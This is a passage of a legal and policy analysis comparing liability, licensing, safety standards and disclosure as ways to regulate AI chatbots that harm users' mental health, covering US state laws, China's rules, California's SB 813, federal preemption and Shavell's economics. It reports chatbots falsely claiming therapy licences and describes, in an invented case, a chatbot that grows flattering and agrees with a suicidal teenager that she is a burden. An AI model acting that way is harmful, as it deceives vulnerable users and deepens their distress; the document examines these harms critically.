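| | Utah, HB 452 | Nevada, AB 406 | Illinois, HB 1806 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | May 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| Main rule | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, and its provider may not sell users' health information | No company may offer AI programmed to provide mental health care, or claim or imply that its AI can provide it | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy |
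| Clinicians' own use of AI | Not restricted by this law | Administrative tasks only | Administrative and supplementary tasks, but no therapeutic conversation with clients |
| Maximum fine per violation | $2,500 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

Utah accepts that people will use therapy chatbots and tries to make them safer. A provider that files a suitable safety policy with the state gains a partial legal defence. Nevada and Illinois instead reserve therapy for humans, and neither state's law lets a chatbot qualify. Therabot could not be licensed in Illinois however good its trial results were. If the FDA authorised a therapy chatbot, a court might have to decide whether Illinois could still forbid it.

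A ban on AI therapy needs a definition of therapy, which raises the problem of intended use again. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health, but it exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. A regulator could argue that a chatbot that comforts a depressed user every night is providing therapy, while OpenAI would reply that ChatGPT has never purported to provide it.

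### Chatbots that claim to have a licence

It is much easier to act against a chatbot that makes false claims about its qualifications. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* describes a Character.AI character that called itself a licensed counsellor and said it had worked in therapy since 1999. A small line at the bottom told users to treat everything the character said as fiction. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the FDA's advisers that many chatbots make such claims.

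Pennsylvania relies on this older part of licensing law in its action over the alleged fake doctor on Character.AI. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, goes further by barring AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a health care licence. The state's licensing boards can enforce it.

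A board in such a case can look up the licence number without having to trace a death to a conversation. The free-speech defence is also weak, because the state may punish a false credential without judging any idea the chatbot expressed.

The remedy is just as limited. Character.AI's "Therapist" chatbot had the worst result in the safety test by Liao and colleagues, and renaming it "Good Listener" would not make it safer.

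### Acne cream in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do a clinician's work. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and supervision loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

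These numbers make sense for acne because most mistakes with an acne cream only irritate the skin, and the patient can stop using it. If the physicians found no serious error among the first 100 patients, Utah could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit would be about 0.6%, which would still be alarming for heart surgery.

An earlier pilot carries more risk. Since January 2026 an AI from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk.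 His association represents doctors, whose work the software takes over, but his worry is reasonable for a patient whose depression has changed since the last prescription.

Both pilots operate under temporary waivers of state rules rather than ordinary licences, and Utah cannot waive federal device law. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* identifies the main legal concern about Doctronic as software practising medicine.

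An official would learn very little about a companion chatbot from the same staged review. A physician can check an acne prescription in minutes against the patient's answers and a short list of creams. One user's conversation with a companion may run to thousands of messages, and there is no list of correct replies to check them against. The first 500 users might all look well after a week even if some would later be harmed, because the harm in many of the lawsuits took months to develop.

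### The licence that Sam Altman asked for

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that would have required some AI companies to register with an independent oversight body. The requirement covered companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The conditions of registration included testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents.

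Congress never enacted it, and Altman changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The two senators introduced a narrower bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers of the most advanced models go through a federal testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. That bill does not appear to have become law either.

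These proposals were mainly about very powerful models and would have helped chatbot users only incidentally. A small companion app that pays for access to a licensed model might not have needed a licence of its own. GPT-4o could have passed a licensing review in May 2024 and still become more flattering through an update a year later.

A company licence has one advantage over product approval, since it can outlast any particular model. An official would check whether the company tests its updates, employs safety staff and reads its own warnings. The companies behind Nomi and Chub AI lacked dedicated safety staff, so they would presumably have failed.

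### China's filing rules

China comes closest to requiring permission for companion chatbots. Five government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026 that took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The firm explains that a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration before it launches such a service, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

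Formally, this is a filing duty rather than a licence, because the provider assesses itself and must submit a report but does not need an official's consent. The difference may be small in practice, since a Chinese company would be unwise to launch after the regulator had expressed doubts about its report. The rules also include a separate system for registering algorithms and a "sandbox" platform for supervised testing, according to China Daily.

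The second assessment is a good idea that other countries could copy. It spares a start-up with 300 users most of the scrutiny it could not afford, and the regulator reviews the product again once many people could be at risk. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% applied to a companion app, 100,000 users would include about 150 who showed signs of suicidal planning.

The same rules forbid content that harms "national honor" or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The officials who receive a provider's report enforce both the safety rules and these political ones, so they can use the same procedure to stop a dangerous companion chatbot or a politically inconvenient one.

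### The case for asking first

Like a safety standard, a licence can apply before anyone is hurt. It also moves the burden of proof from the victim's family to the company, which must show that its chatbot is safe before offering it. The company must produce its test results to get a licence, whereas a plaintiff may spend years trying to obtain them.

Requiring permission before launch also works against companies that could never pay damages for the harm they cause, because they cannot legally sell an unapproved product. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* argues for treating public chatbots such as ChatGPT as high risk, "just like medical device", and evaluating their effects on public health before release.

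This argument is convincing for a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression. The patient is ill, relies on the maker's claim and may give up other care because of it. An antidepressant sold with the same claim would need a trial. For general chatbots, the argument faces four objections.

### Four objections

The first objection is that a general chatbot has no fixed use to approve. A reviewer can ask whether a therapy chatbot reduces depression compared with ordinary care, but can't judge whether ChatGPT is safe without specifying for whom and for what use. In the FDA's hypothetical example, this problem grows as the product's use widens. The objection is close to decisive for open-ended products but fails for narrow ones. An official could still check particular features of a general chatbot, such as its response to a suicidal message, but that amounts to setting a safety standard and delaying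 release until the check is done.

The second is that models change too often. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research group, told the FDA's advisers that evaluating a constantly changing system is nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. This problem has workable solutions for narrow products. A maker can keep using the version that passed the trial, and the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lists future updates that will need no new application. Jacobson suggested that developers test continuously while the FDA audits their testing process. But the maker of a therapy app that runs on another company's model may not control the updates, and the FDA still expects that maker to answer for the finished device.

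Freezing a version would burden a general provider much more, because it updates its chatbot for coding, search and everything else. If OpenAI found that a model was confirming users' delusions, a six-month wait for approval of the fix could also hurt users. Regulators could let companies release emergency fixes first and review them later, but companies would then be tempted to call many updates emergencies.

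Licensing may also protect large companies from competition. OpenAI could afford a department to deal with a licensing agency, but a two-person start-up could not, which is one reason to be suspicious when a market leader asks for licensing. This objection applies to narrow products too. Woebot Health closed its therapy app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements were largely to blame. Woebot's scripted replies made it far more predictable than ChatGPT, which needed no review even though people used it as a therapist. Cheaper reviews and lower fees for small firms would help, but as long as general chatbots need no permission, companies that seek approval will have expenses that their largest competitors avoid.

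The last objection is constitutional. American courts are most hostile to speech restrictions that let an official block words before anyone hears them, which lawyers call prior restraint. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because it lacked safeguards such as a prompt court decision. Courts would be just as hostile to an agency that had to approve everything a general chatbot might discuss, and China's rules show why that hostility is justified.

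Therapy is different, but it is uncertain how different. In 2000 the Ninth Circuit upheld California's licensing of psychoanalysts, although their treatment consists of talk. The Supreme Court has since become less willing to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, so a maker of therapy chatbots might succeed in challenging a licensing requirement. A rule that requires permission only to claim that a chatbot treats an illness would be the easiest to defend, since the company could offer the same chatbot without the claim. It would also leave all general assistants and most companion chatbots unaffected.

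## Does obeying the rules protect a company from lawsuits?

In American law, obeying the rules usually gives a company useful evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't prevent the lawsuit. A company that pays for audits, redesigns its chatbot to meet a standard or waits years for a licence will want more protection in return. Legislators can offer it, but each legal tool they choose affects how the others work. A licence that bars lawsuits leaves victims dependent on the officials who granted it. A standard helps jurors decide what a careful company would have done, and a disclosure rule can produce documents that a family needs in court. Fewer companies would adopt a voluntary standard if nobody could sue those that ignored it.

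### Compliance is only evidence

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges sailed into a storm off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather warnings that sent other vessels into shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court in New York held these owners liable in The T.J. Hooper (1932), named after one of the tugs. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

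Under this rule, an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can find the whole industry careless. If every chatbot company let suicidal users talk all night, none of them could win just by showing that the others did the same. Evidence about the industry can still help a company, as it helped OpenAI in Walters.

Courts usually don't treat compliance with a safety law as a complete defense, because such laws set a minimum. A provider that reminds users every three hours that they are talking to a machine has obeyed New York's statute, but jurors could still find that it did too little for a user with delusions. Compliance should count for more when the rule addresses the exact danger that caused the harm.

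Some states give companies more protection. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question, although a plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. The presumption does little to help chatbot companies today because no federal safety standard covers open-ended conversation.

### Breaking a safety law

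A violation usually hurts a company more than compliance helps it. In California, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the plaintiff establishes four things:

1. The defendant broke a statute or regulation.
2. The violation caused the death or injury.
3. The harm was of the kind that the law was meant to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

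Suppose a provider launches a companion chatbot without the suicide protocol that SB 243 requires, and a user dies after telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The third and fourth conditions seem easy to meet. The family would not have to persuade jurors that a careful company would have had a protocol, but it would still have to prove that the protocol would probably have prevented the death.

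The presumption works best with precise rules. Washington and Oregon mostly require "reasonable measures", so a jury would have to decide what was reasonable before it could find a violation, much as it would in an ordinary negligence case. By contrast, a jury could tell from a chat log whether a provider had enforced the one-hour default limit that Adam's Law sets on children's sessions.

A company can rebut California's presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. In some other states, a violation is only evidence of negligence. The EU's new directive has a similar presumption, but it concerns whether a product was defective rather than whether its maker was careless.

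### The catheter and the nausea drug

Federal approval can protect a company from lawsuits much more than a state safety law can, because a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, including the laws under which people sue for injuries. Two Supreme Court decisions, a year apart, show that this protection depends heavily on the wording of the federal statute.

Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the strictest of the FDA's three routes to market. Congress had forbidden states to impose any safety requirement on a medical device "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that a jury's verdict against the catheter's design would impose such a requirement, so Riegel could not sue over the design. People can still sue if the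 manufacturer departed from what the FDA approved.

Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million because the drug's label, which the FDA had approved, gave too weak a warning. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the Supreme Court let her keep the award by six votes to three. Congress had not written a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

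### Which model would suit a chatbot?

Under the Riegel model, a family whose relative died while using an approved depression chatbot could not argue that the company should have designed it differently. The family could sue only over a departure from the approved terms, such as an unauthorised update that made the chatbot more flattering. Few chatbots would qualify for this protection. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed lawsuits over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review had mainly compared it with older devices. General assistants like ChatGPT have no FDA approval.

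Under the Wyeth model, approval would be evidence in the company's favour, but the family could still argue that the company should have acted on what it learned later. This model suits a product that the provider can change within hours better than one it cannot change freely. In 2011 the Court barred claims over the labels of generic drugs, because their makers had to copy the original label and could not improve it alone. If regulators, for safety, issued a licence that forbade changes to a chatbot without permission, they could unintentionally give the provider the same defence against lawsuits.

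The best argument for Riegel's rule is the Court's point that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Likewise, a jury in a chatbot case will not see the lonely people the chatbot comforts. But the argument assumes that the agency has weighed those benefits against the danger that caused the injury. A reviewer could do that for an insomnia treatment but not for open-ended use, so Wyeth's rule seems much safer for general chatbots.

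A private certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, does not override state law. A company can use it as evidence of care, but only a legislature can make the certificate itself a protection against liability.

### California's SB 813

A safe harbour is a law that protects companies that meet stated conditions. Utah already has a small one for mental health chatbots whose providers file a safety policy. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a much larger one for California. Under his bill, SB 813, the state's attorney general would choose private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone, the certificate would be a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional.

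A group of academics and other AI experts supported the bill because they thought AI changed too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate, while independent experts could keep revising their standards. McNerney added that such a system would improve safety without imposing excessive bureaucracy on developers. A safe harbour also gives companies a strong reason to let outsiders inspect their systems, which few would otherwise be eager to do.

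The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives arguments against protecting certified companies from lawsuits. Those companies would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and the businesses using their systems might prefer not to know about any. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. The committee's staff gave the example of a certified companion chatbot that encouraged users to kill themselves, where the certificate would hinder the family's claim. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, also hoped to become a certifier.

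The shield would have worked especially badly for harms that build up over months, because it depended on whether the system had a certificate "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". If a chatbot reinforced a user's delusion throughout the spring and its provider obtained a certificate in June, the provider could have used the certificate as a defense in a lawsuit over a death in July.

Industry groups also opposed the bill, despite the protection it offered. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the bill excluded industry from the certifying bodies. Trial lawyers argued that a special defence was unnecessary because companies could already tell a court that they had followed a good standard.

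The protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

| Version | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate is a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A certificate creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| June 2026 | No protection |
| Signed September 2026 | An audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive |

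The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill's May 2025 version, whose liability shield was much weaker than it looked. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and strict liability does not depend on whether the developer took care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the bill had no shield, and that AI safety groups supported it while technology trade associations opposed it.

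The final text of the bill, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Audits remain voluntary. An auditor may charge the company it examines, but the fee may not depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to pass every company, though a company can still choose a lenient auditor. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable.

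California's rule is therefore close to the one in The T.J. Hooper, which is roughly what the trial lawyers wanted. That seems right as long as no test can predict how a chatbot will behave over several months. If legislators later want to reward good audits, they could protect audited companies from punitive damages only, the extra sums that punish especially bad conduct. A bereaved family could still recover its actual losses. Several states already give this protection to makers of FDA-approved drugs.

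### Can Washington override the states?

Almost all the American chatbot rules a family could rely on come from the states. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, arguing that companies cannot innovate under 50 different sets of rules. Its proposals and the main bill in Congress treat child safety and lawsuits differently.

| Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Child safety rules | Ordinary lawsuits |
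|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits against states, and loss of some grants | Exempt only from the legislation it proposes | Not mentioned |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress would stop states from regulating AI development | Generally applicable child protection laws exempt | Some claims over other people's crimes at risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Exempt | Exempt if they rest on generally applicable law |

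The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs officials not to propose that Congress override lawful state rules on child safety. But the sections that create a task force to sue states and restrict their broadband funding contain no such exception. The task force could therefore challenge Adam's Law. It would have much more trouble attacking the Raines' lawsuit, which relies mainly on rules about products and negligence that apply to every industry.

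An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has made this point against each of the administration's moves, including a July Federal Trade Commission proposal suggesting that federal law already displaces some state AI rules. Pressure can still change state laws without a court ruling. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination with a weaker one before any judge had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly passing AI laws.

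The White House framework could affect lawsuits more directly. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* says it would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress adopted that wording, OpenAI could cite it against Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting. She would reply that compensation is not a penalty, and that she is suing over OpenAI's own conduct. The defence would be weaker against a claim over a suicide, because no third party committed a crime.

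### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace several state laws on developers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it traded away child safety and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return." In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

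That same month, the White House offered to accept federal online safety laws, including age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Suicides linked to chatbots happen one at a time, so the bill would not override state rules about them. The bill also expressly preserves laws protecting minors, rules for businesses that deploy AI, and generally applicable laws, which should include negligence and product liability.

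Such a clause is useful, but it does not always preserve state-law claims. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. Under the federal car safety statute, compliance did not exempt anyone from liability under state law. The Supreme Court still barred her claim, by five votes to four, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. If a federal rule let chatbot providers choose between parental alerts and crisis hotlines, a company might similarly argue that no jury could hold it liable for choosing hotlines.

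The FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and has the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act. Senate negotiators have been working on a different draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care but also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That duty would help families only if they could sue over a breach and the override left state negligence law alone. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

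Democrats take control of the House in January, and Trahan now wants "floor preemption", under which a federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This would be much better for chatbot users than a ceiling on state protections, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. If a future federal chatbot law required one AI notice per conversation, New York's requirement of a reminder every three hours would look stricter. But a company could argue, citing Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, that reminding an isolated person that they are talking to an AI may do harm.

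## How do the four instruments compare on one case?

Nina is an invented 16-year-old in California. In September 2027 she starts using a homework app from a company with 30 employees. The app runs on a general chatbot that the company rents from a large AI developer, so the homework company is the provider. It has given the chatbot hidden instructions to be warm and encouraging, and has switched on memory so the chatbot can track her coursework.

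In October Nina writes that she feels hopeless. The chatbot gives her a crisis line number and urges her to tell an adult. She tells nobody, but she keeps confiding in the chatbot most evenings. In December the developer updates the model. By February the chatbot is agreeing with Nina that she is a burden to her family, and at the end of the month she attempts suicide. She survives with permanent injuries.

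Nobody at either company read her messages. The failure may have come from the update, the length of the conversation, the memory, the encouraging manner or some combination of these.

### What each instrument would have done

Before launch, the threat of **liability** might have led a company to examine the chatbot, but nobody had to. Nina's parents would probably be the first to notice the failure, when they opened the app after her suicide attempt. California lets an injured person sue every business in the chain that supplied a defective product, so Nina could sue both companies if a court accepted that the chatbot was a product. The developer would blame the instructions and the memory feature, and the homework company would blame the December update. If Nina proved her case, she would receive compensation, minus her lawyers' share. The chatbot would become safer for the next user only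 if the companies decided to change it or a settlement required them to.

No American **licence** covers a general chatbot, so suppose a new agency issued one. The agency would have approved the app for helping with homework, and might have checked how well it explained algebra. What Nina confided to the app fell outside that use. If the agency had licensed only the developer's model, the homework company might have needed no approval at all. After the suicide attempt, the agency could suspend the licence as soon as somebody reported it. That would protect the next user immediately, but it would also cut off students who only wanted algebra help. The agency would pay Nina nothing, and if its approval barred state lawsuits, as in Riegel, she could also lose her claim.

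A safety **standard** could have required the chatbot to pass a crisis test before launch. The chatbot would probably have passed, since it responded well in October. A tester could have caught the later failure by simulating months of conversation, or by repeating the test after the December update if the update caused the failure. State chatbot laws mostly place duties on the provider, so the homework company would be responsible for a model it cannot retrain. Penalties usually go to the state, though Adam's Law would also let Nina sue for her actual losses if the app counts as a companion chatbot. Once a tester had reproduced the failure, the company would have to fix it for every user, and nobody would need to prove what had caused Nina's injuries.

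Under **disclosure** rules, the homework company would have published its crisis protocol and told Nina that she was talking to an AI, which she already knew. An alert to her parents in October might have helped far more, but Adam's Law would not have required one, because it lets a provider offer a crisis line instead. The state could seek a penalty if the published protocol was false. The next user would get the same chatbot and the same notices, though that user's parents might have read about Nina.

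| | Liability | Licence | Standard | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Nothing specific | An official approves a stated use | The chatbot passes required tests | The provider publishes its protocol |
| Who notices the failure | The family, afterwards | The agency, if someone reports it | A tester, if tests are long or repeated | A parent, if an alert arrives |
| Who must answer | Both companies, if Nina proves her case | The licence holder | The company that the rule names | The provider, for missing or false information |
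| Who receives money | Nina | The state, if there is a fine | Usually the state | Usually the state |
| What changes for the next user | Whatever the companies choose to change | The app may close | The company must fix the failure | Better information about the same chatbot |

### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School set out a general way to choose between making companies pay for accidents and making them take precautions. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors:

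- whether the companies or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether anyone would sue it
- how much each system costs to run

Standards and licences are both regulation in this sense. Disclosure fits less well, because it leaves whoever receives the information to take the precaution.

Companies usually know more about their own products than officials do. The companion paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that a regulator knows how risk varies across an industry but not how dangerous each company is. The regulator's best option is therefore a single standard based on the average risk, which leads safer companies to spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. A single standard for all chatbots might require too many precautions for an app that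 students use for ten minutes and too few for a companion that they talk to all night.

But a small company may know less than the regulator, a possibility Shavell covered in an extension of the model. An official who has read incident reports from many providers may know that safeguards weaken over months, while the homework company has never heard of the problem. The threat of a lawsuit will not make a company careful about a risk it badly underestimates.

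Liability tends to cost less to run than inspection, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors also have to check companies that never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) found that this saving should also let courts examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. For example, if auditing each of 500 homework apps cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $50 million. If five serious injuries that year led to lawsuits costing $2 million each, the total would be $10 million. With more than 25 such lawsuits a year, auditing would be cheaper.

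### A worthwhile precaution that nobody takes

Shavell's other two factors, the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit, are easiest to understand in numbers. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p(x)* × *h* is as small as possible. A company that cares only about money will instead minimise

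*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that a victim sues, *y* is the company's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The company ignores any harm that it could not pay for or that nobody would sue over.

Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $600,000 a year is worth taking. Whether a company takes it depends on what it expects to pay if it doesn't.

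| Company | Expected payment without the precaution | Spends the $600,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, always sued | 2% × $50 million = $1 million | Yes |
| Has only $20 million, always sued | 2% × $20 million = $400,000 | No |
| Can pay in full, sued half the time | 50% × 2% × $50 million = $500,000 | No |
| Has only $20 million, sued half the time | 50% × 2% × $20 million = $200,000 | No |

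The precaution would save money for a company certain to be sued only if it had more than $30 million in assets. A company that could pay in full would save money only if it expected a lawsuit more than 60% of the time.

In chatbot cases, fewer than half of the families with good claims may recover damages, because parents may never find the conversations or may be unable to prove causation. If half of the families with good claims sue and half of those win, a solvent company expects to pay only $250,000.

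The two gaps need different remedies. When a company that could pay in full escapes half of its lawsuits, a court can restore the company's incentive by doubling the damages to $100 million in the cases the company loses. Doubling doesn't change the incentive of a company with $20 million, which could not pay even the original $50 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls such a company judgment-proof, and Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests that a chatbot company can be judgment-proof even with millions of users. In Nina's case, the developer has far more money than the homework company, so letting her sue the developer too would give it a reason to build the precaution into the chatbot or require its business customers to take it.

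### When to use both

In Shavell's model, the choice between liability, regulation or both depends on how strongly the threat of lawsuits affects companies. If lawsuits make companies take full account of the harm they cause, regulation adds nothing useful. If companies have hardly any assets or face hardly any lawsuits, regulation alone does as well as the two together. In between, using both works best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would if nobody could sue, because the fear of lawsuits will lead the more dangerous companies to take more care than it requires.

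A regulator might require every provider to pass a short crisis test, while lawsuits encourage companies whose users talk to their chatbots for months to do more. But if passing the test were a complete defence in court, lawsuits would no longer give those companies a reason to exceed the minimum. A liability shield like the one first proposed in SB 813 would have had this effect.

In a 1983 working-paper version of his comparison, Shavell concluded that activities that pose significant health hazards should face direct constraints. A chatbot that suicidal teenagers confide in seems to qualify. But his model assumes that a regulator can specify how much care companies must take. A regulator can require an age check, but not yet good behaviour in the sixth month of a conversation, because nobody can reliably test for it. The model therefore makes regulating open-ended use look easier than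 it is.

### Could insurance fill the gap?

A legislature could require companies to buy insurance if they don't have enough assets to cover the harm they might cause. Suppose the homework company has $20 million and has to insure against the full $50 million. Without the precaution, a fair premium would be $1 million a year, ignoring the insurer's costs. If the insurer can verify the precaution and stops charging for the risk, the company spends $600,000 on the precaution and saves the $1 million premium.

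The result reverses if the insurer cannot verify the company's precautions. The premium is then $1 million whatever the company does, so a fully insured company has no financial reason to spend another $600,000. Without insurance, it would at least risk losing its own $20 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, showed that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe their care, but may make them less careful otherwise.

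An insurer could easily check whether the homework app alerts parents and whether anyone reads its safety flags. The insurer would find it much harder to check how the chatbot treats a student after six months, for the same reasons a regulator would.

Compulsory insurance can also keep useful products off the market. A start-up whose app does students more good than harm may be unable to pay a $1 million premium before it has earned anything. Shavell therefore found that the best requirement may be for less than full cover.

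American insurers are meanwhile moving in the opposite direction. For years they covered AI losses under ordinary business policies because nothing in the wording excluded them, an arrangement that, according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, coverage lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

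- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

Nina suffered a bodily injury, so CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 could leave the homework company uninsured against her claim. CG 40 48 would not affect her claim, though it would affect a claim by someone the chatbot had falsely called a criminal.

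Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these forms. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies still did not mention AI in September 2026, which could lead to disputes over claims. The homework company might not find out whether it was insured until Nina sued.

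Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They make money by spreading risk over many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. As Lyons explains, AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims, and insurers have little past experience to base prices on. The December update would have reached every app that used the developer's model, so an insurer that had covered 200 of those apps might have insured the same risk 200 times.

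Rich developers have trouble with insurance too. Before its planned IPO, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Most chatbot harms are much smaller than such a catastrophe, so they should be easier to insure. But if insurers refuse to cover chatbots at all, a law requiring insurance becomes a ban, and insurers end up deciding which chatbots may operate.

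### Could the government make the other instruments work?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four proposals for regulating AI in the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Registration means giving the government information about a system without necessarily waiting for its approval. For each proposal, they asked whether companies could technically comply, whether agencies could enforce it, and which other goals it might damage.

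| Proposal | Technical difficulty | Difficulty for agencies | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some information is impossible to collect | Knowing what to ask for and checking the answers | An ineffective rule that burdens companies |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Too many systems, evasion, overlapping agencies | Less independent evaluation |
| Licensing | No standard fits every use | Expertise to grant, monitor and revoke licences | Less competition |
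| Auditing | Few agreed criteria | Keeping auditors independent | High expense |

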